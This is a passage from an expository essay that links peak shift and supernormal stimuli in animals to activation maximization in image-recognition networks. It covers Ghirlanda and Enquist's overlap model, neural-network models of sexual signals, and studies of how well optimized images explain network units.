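Animals respond differently to intensity and wavelength. In 1975 Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained two groups of rats to tell a noise of 78 decibels from one of 87 decibels. The louder noise was the signal for reinforcement (S+) for one group, and the quieter noise was S+ for the other. In both groups, responses rose steadily from the other noise (S−) to S+ and kept rising beyond it, rather than falling again as they do for wavelength.

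The rats trained on the quieter noise responded most to noises that were quieter still, so the result can't be explained simply by louder noises being more exciting. Rats in both groups responded most to noises that differed from S+ in the same direction as S+ differed from the other training noise, whether that direction was louder or quieter.

Spence's theory can't produce this result without changes, because the difference between two bell curves returns to zero far from both. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, identifies a wider problem for theories in which animals respond to a new stimulus according to its similarity to a familiar one. Nothing is more similar to S+ than S+ itself, so if only similarity mattered, any change to S+ should weaken the response.

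In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from ethology and psychology, covering insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They found that response gradients took the same two shapes throughout. On rearrangement dimensions, the gradient peaks close to a familiar stimulus, and the peak response is not much stronger than the response to that stimulus. On intensity dimensions, the gradient often rises along the whole dimension, and some new stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. The shapes depended little on the species, the sense, the behavior, or whether the response was learned or inherited.

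If this is right, large supernormal effects should come mostly from changes that add or remove stimulation, and changes that only rearrange it should have modest effects. Many changes to natural features do both. A longer bill, for example, covers more of the chick's retina and also different parts of it.

### Penalties on one side

Neither of these explanations accounts for where an untrained animal's preference comes from. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed that natural selection penalizes errors in one direction only. Suppose a bird's nest often has pebbles nearby that are smaller than its eggs, but nothing egg-shaped that is larger. A bird that sits on undersized objects wastes its time and leaves fewer offspring. A bird that prefers oversized eggs does just as well as its neighbours, because it never encounters one. Selection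 therefore weakens the response to undersized objects but not to oversized ones.

If this argument is right, we should be able to predict the direction of the bias from the animal's surroundings. The strongest response should fall beyond the natural range, on whichever side responding does the animal no harm. If there are harmful objects on both sides, the preference should peak near the natural value. If a population began to meet oversized objects regularly and suffered for responding to them, the preference should fade over the generations.

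But a lack of penalties only allows a preference for large eggs and doesn't produce one, since a bird that responded equally to all eggs above a certain size would also escape any penalty. Generalization could produce the preference. If selection against responding to pebbles also weakens the response to anything slightly pebble-like, birds will respond a little less to the smallest real eggs but no less to very large ones. This is Spence's mechanism again, operating over generations instead of training sessions.

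### Measuring overlap

Ghirlanda and Enquist's 1999 model aims to cover all three cases with one piece of arithmetic. It starts from the sense organs. Each stimulus is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each receptor, giving how active that receptor is. The overlap between two stimuli a and b is

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Mathematicians call this the scalar product. It is large when the same receptors are highly active in both lists. Unlike similarity, it has no upper limit at identity, so a brighter version of a stimulus can overlap with the original more than the original overlaps with itself. Ghirlanda and Enquist show how the two ideas are related:

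a·b = ½(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − distance²)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which Ghirlanda and Enquist use to measure intensity. Overlap therefore depends on both closeness and intensity, while similarity depends only on closeness.

Now write s+ for a stimulus that the animal responds to strongly and s− for one that it responds to weakly, whether through training or evolution. The index of responding to any stimulus s is

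d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

A higher value of d means a stronger response. To see what happens beyond s+, take the straight line that runs from s− through s+:

s(x) = s− + x(s+ − s−)

At x = 0 this is s−, at x = 1 it is s+, and larger values of x give stimuli that exaggerate the difference between them. Putting s(x) into the formula for d gives

d(s(x)) = x‖s+ − s−‖² + s−·s+ − s−·s−

The last two terms don't depend on x. The number multiplying x is a sum of squares, so it is positive whenever the two stimuli differ. The index therefore rises at a constant rate along the line until a receptor reaches its minimum or maximum, and it does not peak at s+.

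For example, suppose the animal sees two lamps and has one receptor for each. The rewarded display is s+ = (0.6, 0.3), with the first lamp brighter, and the unrewarded display is s− = (0.3, 0.6), with the second brighter.

| Display | x | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s− = (0.3, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0 |
| s+ = (0.6, 0.3) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
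| (0.9, 0) | 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The last display, with one lamp bright and the other off, has the highest index of the four. The animal has never seen this display, and all four give the same total stimulation, 0.9.

The index ranks the displays but doesn't give the size of the response. An index of 0.27 against 0.09 means that the animal should respond more to the new display, but not necessarily three times as much. The value for s− is negative, so it can't be a count of pecks. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that ratios of d may be a rough guide to relative response strength, but they say this extension still needs work.

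The new display has the same total stimulation as s+, but it is more intense by the model's own measure, the length of the list of receptor activities (0.90 against 0.67). Concentrating a fixed total on fewer receptors always increases this length. If we dimmed the single lamp until the lengths matched, its index would fall to about 0.20, which is still higher than that of s+. So most of the advantage in this example comes from the rearrangement, and the rest from intensity.

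Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed an experiment with two white lights. Most theories would classify the displays as varying in pattern, not intensity, and would predict that the response peaks before the end of the line of displays. The overlap model predicts that the response keeps rising to the end.

### Why wavelength has a peak

The index always rises along a straight line, but Hanson's pigeons had a peak because a steady change in wavelength traces a curved path in terms of receptor activity. Each receptor responds most to one wavelength and less to those on either side. As the wavelength changes, one receptor's activity rises and then falls while another's is still rising. The path therefore starts in the direction that exaggerates the difference between s+ and s−, then bends away.

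Ghirlanda and Enquist simulated this with 50 receptors whose preferred values were evenly spaced along the dimension. With s+ at position 20 and s− at position 35, the two overlapped so little that the peak stayed at s+. When they moved s− closer, the peak shifted to the side of s+ away from s−. It shifted further as the gap shrank, which matches the pattern in Hanson's data.

The same simulation shows why the peak shifts only when the negative stimulus is on the same dimension as s+. When Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a tone of 1,000 hertz but not for responding during silence, the birds responded most at 1,000 hertz. Silence overlaps equally with every tone, so subtracting it doesn't move the peak. The peak stays at s+ because no other tone of equal intensity overlaps with s+ as much as s+ itself does.

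The model also fits results from training with two rewarded stimuli. Kalish and Guttman found in 1957 that pigeons' responses had two peaks when the rewarded wavelengths were 30 nm apart, but a single peak in between when they were 10 nm apart. This merged peak was only slightly higher, whereas adding the two bell curves together would have made it much higher. Adding a second positive overlap to the index reproduces both shapes and the small increase.

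It also predicts a mirror image of peak shift, with the weakest response beyond s−. This is hard to see in most experiments because animals barely respond to S−. Norman Guttman avoided this problem in 1965 by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nm, so that they pecked at all of them. He then stopped rewarding one colour while still rewarding another 10 nm away. As predicted, the pigeons pecked least at a colour on the far side of the unrewarded one.

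Findings about shapes are the hardest for the model to explain. Pigeons trained on a vertical line respond less the further a line tilts, with the usual bell-shaped gradient. But lines at different tilts cross only near their centres, so on the retina a line tilted by 30 degrees may overlap with the vertical no more than one tilted by 80 degrees. To address this, Ghirlanda and Enquist apply the same arithmetic at a later stage, to cells that each combine signals from a group of neighbouring receptors. This is reasonable, since the visual cortex has cells like that. But they acknowledge the risk of choosing whichever stage gives the right answer, which starting from the receptors was meant to avoid.

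The model also leaves out how the animal learned its responses, so it can't explain why a peak shift occurs when S+ and S− alternate during training but not when they are presented in long separate blocks.

### Applying this to supernormal stimuli

In their 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. In both, responses to familiar stimuli interfere with one another and shift the strongest response to an unfamiliar stimulus. They treat learning and evolution as two ways of acquiring the same kind of association.

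Zebra finches are an intermediate case. They learn early in life what each sex looks like from their parents. In a 1995 thesis, D. R. Vos found that males preferred females whose beak colour was further from their father's than their mother's was. Nobody rewarded or punished these birds, but the mother seems to have served as s+ and the father as s−.

With inherited responses, it is hard to know what s− was. For the ringed plover's speckled egg, Ghirlanda and Enquist take the sandy nest as the negative stimulus. A real egg has patches both lighter and darker than the sand. Moving further along the line from nest to egg makes the light patches lighter and the dark patches darker, which gives something like the black-on-white egg that plovers preferred. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggested testing a reversed egg, with light speckles on a dark shell. This egg lies on the far side of the nest from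 the real egg, so plovers should like it even less than a plain sand-coloured one.

That would be a good test if researchers chose the negative stimulus (s−) in advance, but for most supernormal stimuli they choose it after seeing the result. The male grayling's preference for dark females fits if s− was something pale, and the gull chick's liking for white stripes on a red rod would fit if s− was something plain. Nearly any preference can be explained this way. Hanson avoided the problem by choosing his s− before testing any birds. So the claim that the two effects have gradients of the same shape is well supported, but the claim that they have the same cause is a plausible guess.

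### Networks that preferred longer tails

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak tried to show that biases like these arise without anyone building them in. Biologists already had two standard explanations for extravagant male ornaments such as the peacock's tail. In one, a taste for long tails spreads because females who have it produce sons who inherit long tails and attract mates. In the other, a long tail is such a burden that only a healthy male can carry it. Enquist and Arak proposed that females might prefer exaggerated males simply because of how recognition works.

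Enquist and Arak used tiny artificial neural networks, of a kind later developed into image-recognition programs. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes a square "retina" of 6 by 6 receptors, a middle layer of ten units and a single output unit. Enquist and Arak trained the networks on crude pictures of birds made of filled squares. The networks were to accept a bird with a tail two squares long, which stood for a male of the right species, and reject one with a tail one square long. In tests with birds not used in training, the networks responded more strongly to birds with even longer tails than to the correct one.

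In a second paper that year, "Hidden preferences and the evolution of signals", Arak and Enquist trained networks to tell apart flowers with petals of different lengths and again found a bias. They called such a preference "hidden" because it has no effect until a suitable signal appears. Females might prefer three-square tails for thousands of generations with no effect, until a mutant male grew one and left more offspring than his rivals.

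Masashi Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa tried to reproduce the tail result and couldn't. They built a network with the same structure and trained it with a genetic algorithm. In each generation, they tested each of 20 networks on 150 pictures: 50 of the correct bird, 50 of the wrong bird and 50 random patterns, with the birds shifted and rotated. A network gained a point for accepting the correct bird and lost one for accepting anything else. They then made two copies of each of the ten best networks, with small random changes to some of the copies' weights, and repeated the process for 10,000 generations.

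The trained networks accepted the correct bird 98.1% of the time and the wrong bird 2.6% of the time. They often accepted the bird with a three-square tail, but significantly less often than the correct one. Kamo also tested fractional tails, made by shading the last square grey, in case the peak had shifted by less than a whole square. The peak was still at two squares.

He concluded that Enquist and Arak's result was "completely wrong" and suspected that they had stopped training too early or selected the best networks less strictly, but their paper didn't describe the procedure fully enough to check. To test whether his own networks had trained for so long that they had merely memorized the pictures, he withheld some positions of the correct bird during training. The networks accepted these positions more often as training went on, the opposite of what memorizing would produce.

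Some of Kamo's variations suggest that the choice of pictures to reject also contributed to the disagreement. His standard random patterns had five to eight filled squares, so that the networks couldn't identify the correct bird by counting. As a result, the networks also learned to reject pictures with many filled squares. When he used random patterns with only two filled squares, the networks accepted a bird with extra-long wings about as often as the correct one. In Staddon's terms, the standard patterns put penalties on both sides, while the two-square patterns put them mostly on one side. Even then, the bias did not become a true supernormal preference. When Kamo left out the random patterns, so that the short-tailed bird was the only thing to reject, the networks still favored the correct bird, although both Spence's theory and the overlap model predict a preference for longer tails.

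It seems that small networks sometimes have such biases, depending on what they are trained to reject and for how long. Kamo's results are good evidence against Enquist and Arak's suggestion that the biases are inevitable.

### Are such networks anything like animals?

Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford raised a different objection in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995). They argued that even if the networks do prefer exaggerated signals, this may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses in real animals. In their view, models with a handful of units could not support general claims about how animals perceive signals. They did not object to more sophisticated networks, which do capture known properties of vision.

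The pictures give some reason to agree, because adding a square to a bird's tail activates more receptors, which makes tail length on this retina partly an intensity dimension. Hanson's pigeons, by contrast, shifted their peak along a dimension where total stimulation barely changed. A network that responded to long tails because they fill more squares would be more like a rat responding to a louder noise than like those pigeons.

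Dawkins and Guilford made a related criticism of work on symmetry. In 1994 Enquist and Arak, and separately Rufus Johnstone, reported that networks trained to recognize signals came to respond more strongly to symmetrical ones, even when symmetry carried no information about the sender. Enquist and Arak argued that a network has to recognize an object from different positions and angles, and a symmetrical object looks more alike from each of them. Dawkins and Guilford replied that real animals are unlikely to handle changing viewpoints as these networks do, and that the preference may be an artefact of how the modellers set up the task. This objection seems stronger than the one about exaggeration, because peak shift is well documented in animals, whereas the argument about symmetry depends on the networks handling changes of viewpoint as animals do.

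One reply is Ghirlanda's 2002 review, which compared several models of generalization. Simple models reproduced a wide range of animal data, on both intensity and rearrangement dimensions, as long as their inputs matched what the sense organs do. Models with unrealistic inputs failed on intensity. This suggests that having few units is less of a problem than Dawkins and Guilford thought, at least for simple stimuli like lights and tones. It gives little support for using a 36-square retina to model how a peahen sees a peacock.

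The other reply is that every possible recognition mechanism, not just a particular network, must have biases. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, start by imagining an animal that stores the best response to each stimulus separately. With only 1,000 receptors, each on or off, it would need 2^1000 stored responses, far more than any brain or genome could hold. Any real animal has to use a more compact rule that covers many stimuli, including ones it has never met. Natural selection can't have tested the rule on those, so some of its responses to them will be wrong.

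They tested this with a simple game. An "actor", such as a courting male, always benefits from more effort by a "reactor", such as a female. The reactor's own payoff from an effort x is x − x², which is highest at x = 0.5. Actors can have various appearances, and reactors have a separate inherited response to each one. When there was only one possible appearance, reactors settled at 0.5. With more appearances, actors got reactors to put in more than that. Responses to appearances that no actor was using didn't affect anyone's success, so they drifted at random, and some drifted above 0.5. When a mutant actor had one of those appearances, it spread. Reactors then evolved a weaker response to it, but by then their responses to other appearances had drifted upwards.

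The reactors in this first version had no peak shift or sense organs, only untested responses, so supernormal stimuli can arise without the mechanisms behind peak shift. But drift alone has no particular direction, so the winning appearances should be arbitrary. A consistent preference for larger, darker or louder signals needs an additional cause, such as generalization or one-sided selection.

When Enquist and colleagues replaced the stored responses with a small network, actors still exploited reactors, but less. One reason was that the network tended not to give the same response to very different stimuli. Another was that all its responses came through a common output, which was hard to push far from the best effort. After 150,000 generations, they froze one side and let the other keep evolving. Actors became better at exploiting frozen reactors, while reactors facing frozen actors evolved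 back to the best effort. So selection can remove a bias towards a signal that animals keep meeting, leaving biases towards signals they haven't met yet.

The general argument is convincing, but it shows only that biases exist somewhere among all the stimuli an animal has never met, not that they favour long tails. For evidence of biases towards particular traits, Enquist and colleagues point to real animals. In some groups of frogs and fish, males of one species have a courtship trait that males of a related species lack, yet females of both species prefer it. This is good evidence for hidden preferences, because females of the second species prefer a trait that none of their own males have. It doesn't show whether the preference comes from learning to tell species apart, from the way the senses respond to stronger signals, or from ancestors whose males once had the trait.

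## Images optimized for units in artificial networks

To find an animal's hidden preferences, biologists have to guess which signals might reveal them and then build those signals. Researchers studying an image-recognition network know every weight and can compute the response to any picture, so they can search directly for one that draws a stronger response instead of guessing. They can also compare the result with over a million photographs, which would be impossible with a gull.

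### Climbing towards a stronger response

Activation maximization looks for the picture

x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and "arg max" means the input at which it is largest. Nguyen and colleagues credit Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others with introducing the problem under this name.

The step-by-step search described earlier, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, is called gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this method finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve.

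The choice of a(x) also matters. For a unit in the last layer, we could maximize either its raw activation or the probability that the network gives to its category. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking pictures from the raw activation, because the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to suppress the other categories. But a picture that maximizes a unit's raw activation may not be specific to that unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that a picture optimized for "hartebeest" will probably also excite the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope.

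### The best input for a linear unit

The simplest possible unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

a(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The derivative with respect to each pixel is just that pixel's weight, so every step of the search adds a small multiple of w to the picture. Without a limit, the activation would grow forever. So suppose that the picture has a fixed size r, meaning that its squared pixel values add up to r². Then

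a(x) = ‖w‖ r cos θ

where θ is the angle between the picture and the weights, treating both as arrows. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the best picture is x* = r w/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the weights.

For example, take a unit with weights (2, 1, −2), which have length 3, and consider inputs of length 3. The input (3, 0, 0) gives an activation of 6, and (1, 2, −2) gives 8. Using the weights themselves as the input gives 9, and every other input of that length gives a lower activation.

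Ghirlanda and Enquist's index of responding is a linear unit of this kind. Its weights are s+ − s−, the stimulus the animal responds to minus the one it doesn't. The best stimulus of a given size is therefore proportional to that difference, not to s+. In the two-lamp example, the difference was (0.3, −0.3). A lamp can't have negative brightness, so the best display has the first lamp on and the second off, which was also the display with the highest index. For a linear detector, then, the theory of peak shift and activation maximization give the same stimulus.

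By the same formula, the optimized image activates the unit 1/cos θ times as strongly as the best photograph of equal size, where θ is the angle between that photograph and the weights. A relative activation of 1.8 corresponds to an angle of about 56 degrees. At that angle, the photograph could share a good deal with the weights and still produce only a little over half of the largest possible response.

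Real pictures also have limits on each pixel. If every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, the best input for the weights (2, 1, −2) is (1, 1, 0). A unit with weights (0.1, 5, −3) has the same best input, so we can no longer work out the weights from the picture. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that, with such limits, we can't always recover even a linear unit from its best and worst inputs.

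Units deep in a network aren't linear, because each layer applies a function to its totals, usually one that turns negative values into zero. Such a unit still behaves roughly like a linear one for small changes to any particular picture. The search moves the picture in the direction of the unit's local weights, but these change as the picture changes.

### Keeping the image legible

Plain gradient ascent on a deep network usually produces an image that looks like noise. Olah and colleagues describe it as "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in real life. They suspect these patterns arise partly because many networks skip positions or pool neighbouring ones between layers, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the unit normally detects also appears, but the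 fine patterns dominate.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

The penalty R(x) is large for pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. One common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Blurring the picture slightly at each step has a similar effect, but it also weakens real edges.

Another remedy is to move the picture around during the search. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, changed its scale by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again. This keeps patterns that work only at one exact position from building up. They also represented the picture as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and scaled the waves so that fine ones grew more slowly. They ran this search for 2,560 steps.

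*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these constraints reduce the activation. Its method, MACO, also describes the picture as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and searches only over how the waves line up, because people recognize objects mainly from this alignment. MACO also crops the picture at random and adds noise during the search.

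The full MACO method reached an average activation of 5.12 when maximizing the raw activation of units in the last layer of FlexiViT, a more recent kind of image-recognition network. Removing a final masking step made almost no difference, but also removing the random crops raised the activation to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. As the activation rose, the images became less similar to real photographs. The method of Olah and colleagues showed the same trade-off, with an activation of 3.22 with its random transformations and 12.4 without them.

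The size of an optimized image's advantage depends partly on how natural the researcher requires it to look. The same unit can seem two to four times as excitable depending on this choice. An experimenter who varies a gull model by hand doesn't face it, because nobody can paint the fine patterns that an unconstrained search finds.

### Searching through an image generator

A stronger constraint is to search only among pictures that a second network, called a generator, can produce. The generator turns a short code h into a picture G(h), and the search is for the code that maximizes a(G(h)). In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the code has 4,096 numbers, and the generator was trained to rebuild photographs from the activity they caused in a late layer of CaffeNet, an image-recognition network. A small change in the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way.

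If the derivatives are available, gradient ascent works on the code as it did on the pixels. If they aren't, a genetic algorithm can search the codes using only the measured responses. Ponce and colleagues used this method, called XDream, on monkeys. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) tested it on artificial units without using their weights.

In these tests, each generation had 20 codes. To make a new code, the algorithm drew two parents at random, with stronger codes more likely to be chosen. By default, the new code took half of its numbers from each parent, and the algorithm then randomly altered half of those numbers. According to *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, mixing parents isn't essential, but the search fails without random alterations or without favouring stronger codes.

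A generator's own biases also shape the picture, and Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the generator. This ambiguity affects how we interpret the picture, but not the measured activation, which comes from the unit itself. Xiao and Kreiman also checked that the method didn't depend on a close match between the two networks. A generator based on photographs of objects worked well for units in PlacesCNN, a network trained mainly on scenes.

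### How much stronger the responses are

The unit that reached 72.42 in the XDream tests is in the last layer of CaffeNet and was trained to respond to goldfish. The search used 10,000 images over 500 generations, and the activation stopped rising after about 300. To compare equal numbers of images, Xiao and Kreiman also showed the unit 10,000 random photographs from ImageNet. The best of these, a goldfish, reached 30.67, while the best in all of ImageNet reached 40.55. The optimized image therefore activated the unit 2.4 times as strongly as the best photograph in the sample, and 1.8 times as strongly as the best in ImageNet.

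Xiao and Kreiman tested about 100 units from each of four layers in seven networks. In 26 of these 28 layers, the optimized images were significantly better than the best photograph in ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers of two related networks, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. In those layers, the optimized images weren't even significantly better than the best of 10,000 random photographs.

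Relative activation was highest in the late layers of every network and the middle layers of most, and lower in early and output layers. This held for several generators, so the pattern probably comes from the networks rather than the generators. Early layers may have lower values because their units respond to small, simple patches, and a million photographs contain so many of these that some will be close to ideal. Output units may have lower values partly because ImageNet includes the photographs used in training. Training had directly pushed the goldfish unit to respond strongly to goldfish photographs, which would raise its natural maximum.

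These figures probably understate how strongly the units can be activated. In later layers, starting from the best 20 photographs gave slightly better final images than starting from random codes, so the random starts had not reached the maximum. Two other search algorithms also beat the genetic algorithm on late and output units in CaffeNet, but the genetic algorithm coped better with noise, which is why it suits living neurons. When Xiao and Kreiman made the units noisy, with only about five simulated spikes for a good picture, the search still found super stimuli for around half the units in all but the deepest layer they tested.

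Usually, no single picture is clearly the best for a unit. Optimizations from ten random starts typically ended at activations within about 10% of each other, but the pictures differed pixel by pixel. Xiao and Kreiman blended the codes of pairs of these pictures and tested the results. In the later layers, the halfway pictures activated the unit less than either original, though still more than most photographs. The unit's activation seems to have either several separate peaks or a curved ridge, so a straight line between two good pictures passes through weaker ones.

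### The natural maximum depends on the sample

The goldfish unit shows that the natural maximum rises with the number of photographs. A simple model shows how fast. Suppose that the chance of a random photograph driving a unit above some level r is

P(activation > r) = e^(−r/σ)

where σ is a constant that sets the scale. This is an exponential tail, in which each further step of size σ makes a response about 2.7 times rarer. Among n photographs, about one should exceed the level at which n·e^(−r/σ) = 1, which is r = σ ln n. The exact average of the maximum is a little higher:

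expected maximum = σ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ σ(ln n + 0.58)

| Photographs | Expected maximum, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 2,550 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 1,431,167 | 14.8 |

Suppose an optimized image draws a response 40% above that of the best of 2,550 photographs. Its response is 1.4 × 8.4 = 11.8. By the usual definition it is a super stimulus, but its response is well below the 14.8 we would expect from the best photograph in ImageNet. To match that, its response would have to be about 75% above that of the best of the 2,550 photographs.

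The comparison depends on the shape of the tail. If responses followed a bell curve centred on zero, the expected maxima for the smallest and largest sets would be about 3.5 and 4.9 standard deviations. The largest set's maximum would then be only about 40% higher than the smallest set's, and the optimized image would roughly match it. In both cases, a relative activation of 1.4 against a few thousand photographs is weak evidence that no natural image could produce as strong a response.

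In XDream's sampling tests, Xiao and Kreiman drew random samples of different sizes from ImageNet. The best activation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, as expected from an exponential tail. But for the goldfish unit, going from 10,000 photographs to the whole collection raised the maximum by 32%, less than the 51% predicted by the simple model. An exponential tail that starts from an activation of about 11, with a σ of about 2, would fit both maxima.

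If we extend that line, ImageNet would need roughly ten trillion photographs for the best one to match the optimized image. This estimate is crude because it rests on two measurements from one unit, and the tail may not continue that far. But it suggests that this optimized image's lead is not due to a small sample of photographs.

The choice of photographs matters as well as the number. Xiao and Kreiman also drew samples from only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which is closer to how neuroscientists often choose pictures. For late layers, this gave significantly lower maxima than sampling from the whole collection. The goldfish unit shows why, since ten random categories have only a 1% chance of including goldfish. An experimenter who chooses pictures based on a guess about what a unit responds to can do much better than this if the guess is right, but can do worse if it is wrong.

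Training can shrink the gap too. Geirhos and colleagues examined a network whose training had included small, deliberately misleading changes to the photographs. Optimized images and photographs produced more similar activations in this network, and for some units certain photographs produced slightly higher activation than the optimized image. So a detector doesn't always produce a large excess, just as Kamo's networks didn't always favour longer tails.

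### Units that respond to curves

A strong response to an optimized image doesn't show that the image resembles what the unit normally responds to. The best evidence for such a resemblance comes from ten units in a middle layer of InceptionV1, another image-recognition network. Each unit responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover most angles. The network was trained to name objects, not to detect curves.

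Activation maximization produces a picture of curves for every unit in the family, even when the objective also rewards a set of pictures for being different from one another. If a unit responded equally well to something else, such as a face, rewarding differences should have helped to reveal that.

One unit in the family is active in only about 11% of cases, and the photographs that excite it most contain curves like those in its optimized image. Weaker responses come from curves that are too flat or slightly misaligned, and activations near zero come mostly from straight lines or pictures without curves. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle push the unit's total furthest below zero. A researcher sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the categories matched the levels of activation well. Because strong responses are rare, each category's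 share of the unit's average output also matters. Clear and imperfect curves together account for 55% of that output, and some of the rest seems to come from faint curves that the researcher missed.

Experimenters can also test the unit with drawn curves, changing one property at a time. The best of these simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. This figure uses the average photograph as its baseline, not the best one, so it isn't a relative activation. It still shows that an extreme response doesn't require a strange picture. Changing the angle reduced the response, while changing the colour or brightness made little difference, as we would expect from a unit that detects curves.

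The positive activations of this unit also follow an exponential distribution, so the tail assumed in the sampling example is realistic for at least one unit.

The match is imperfect. Tiny changes in a drawn curve's angle or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The optimized images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which a person asked to draw an ideal curve would probably leave out. These lines appear for curve units in many networks and may reflect real objects, such as wheel spokes, or may simply increase contrast, as Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested for the rings on their rod.

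Curve units are unusually easy to interpret from optimized images. Olah and colleagues found another unit in InceptionV1 whose optimized images showed cats, foxes and cars. For a different unit, a single optimized image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. Generating several different images showed that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur, and a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also excited it. An optimized image can therefore excite a unit and still suggest the wrong description of what the unit responds to.

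### What people learn from the images

If optimized images show what causes a unit to respond, people who study them should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 people recruited online. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, then two copies of a photograph that excited it, each with a square patch covering a different part. They had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, and random guessing would be right half the time.

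| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs that strongly excite the unit | 67% |
| A mixture of both | 67% |
| The same kind of photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Optimized images helped participants, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with optimized images and 73% with photographs, so a lack of expertise or effort among the participants is unlikely to explain the result. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden would have scored 63% without reference images.

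The task may be too coarse to show the advantage of optimized images. They are supposed to separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face, but a patch of 90 by 90 pixels may cover both. However, in an earlier experiment by the same group, people chose which of two whole photographs excited a unit more, and example photographs helped them more than optimized images did. Neither experiment supports the idea that more extreme examples are more informative.

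Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-patch test with 174 people, using output units from three networks. People shown images made with Olah and colleagues' method did not do significantly better than people shown none. People shown MACO images did better than those shown the older method's images. MACO's images are closer to photographs in their mix of coarse and fine detail, which suggests that unnatural detail was part of the problem. However, Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation of a network.

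### The same best image, different behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's optimized image can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the images that appear during activation maximization with 99.5% accuracy. For photographs, the circuit passed on the activity of the original unit, for example one that responds to feathers. For images from activation maximization, it passed on the activity of a different unit, such as one for donuts. Optimizing an image for the feather unit then produced an image of donuts. With every output unit altered in this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

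Their second trick depends on the excess. They added filters to another network that stayed silent unless the activation rose above the highest level that photographs had produced. The network's accuracy on photographs didn't change, but the search climbed past that level, switched on the added filters and ended up with nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the layer. A unit can do anything in the range between its activation for the best photograph and its activation for the optimized image without affecting its normal work. Ordinary training doesn't add tricks in this range, but it doesn't constrain what happens there either, just as natural selection doesn't constrain an animal's response to signals it never meets.

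To test whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that different pictures caused in each layer of InceptionV1. On their scale, two photographs of the same category, such as two cats, had a similarity of 1, and photographs of different categories had a similarity of 0. Images optimized for a category scored close to 0 against photographs of that category through the first two thirds of the network, which means that these layers responded to a cat photograph and an image optimized to excite the cat unit about as differently as they did to photographs of a cat and an airplane. The similarity rose only towards the end of the network.

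Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain this. Photographs of objects outside the network's categories still resembled other photographs of the same kind of object much more than the optimized images resembled photographs from the categories they were optimized for. But the test covered only output units and one method of making optimized images, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on curve units in a middle layer.

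Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that applies to any method based on maxima. Suppose a unit's response depends on one number between 0 and 1. One unit stays at its minimum until 0.5 and then rises steadily to its maximum at 1. Another rises from its minimum at 0 to its maximum at 0.5 and then stays there. Both have a minimum at 0 and a maximum at 1, so we can't identify the unit from these extremes, even though at 0.5 one unit is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general.

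This is a worst-case result, as they acknowledge. It rules out a guarantee, but optimized images could still be informative about most units that training produces, and people in the covered-patch test learned something from them. For 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues started the search from photographs and measured how sharply its path turned. Units whose paths started out straighter tended to be easier for people to interpret, though the correlation between turning and interpretability was modest (−0.36). This fits the linear case, where the search never has to turn and the best image of a given size reveals the weights.

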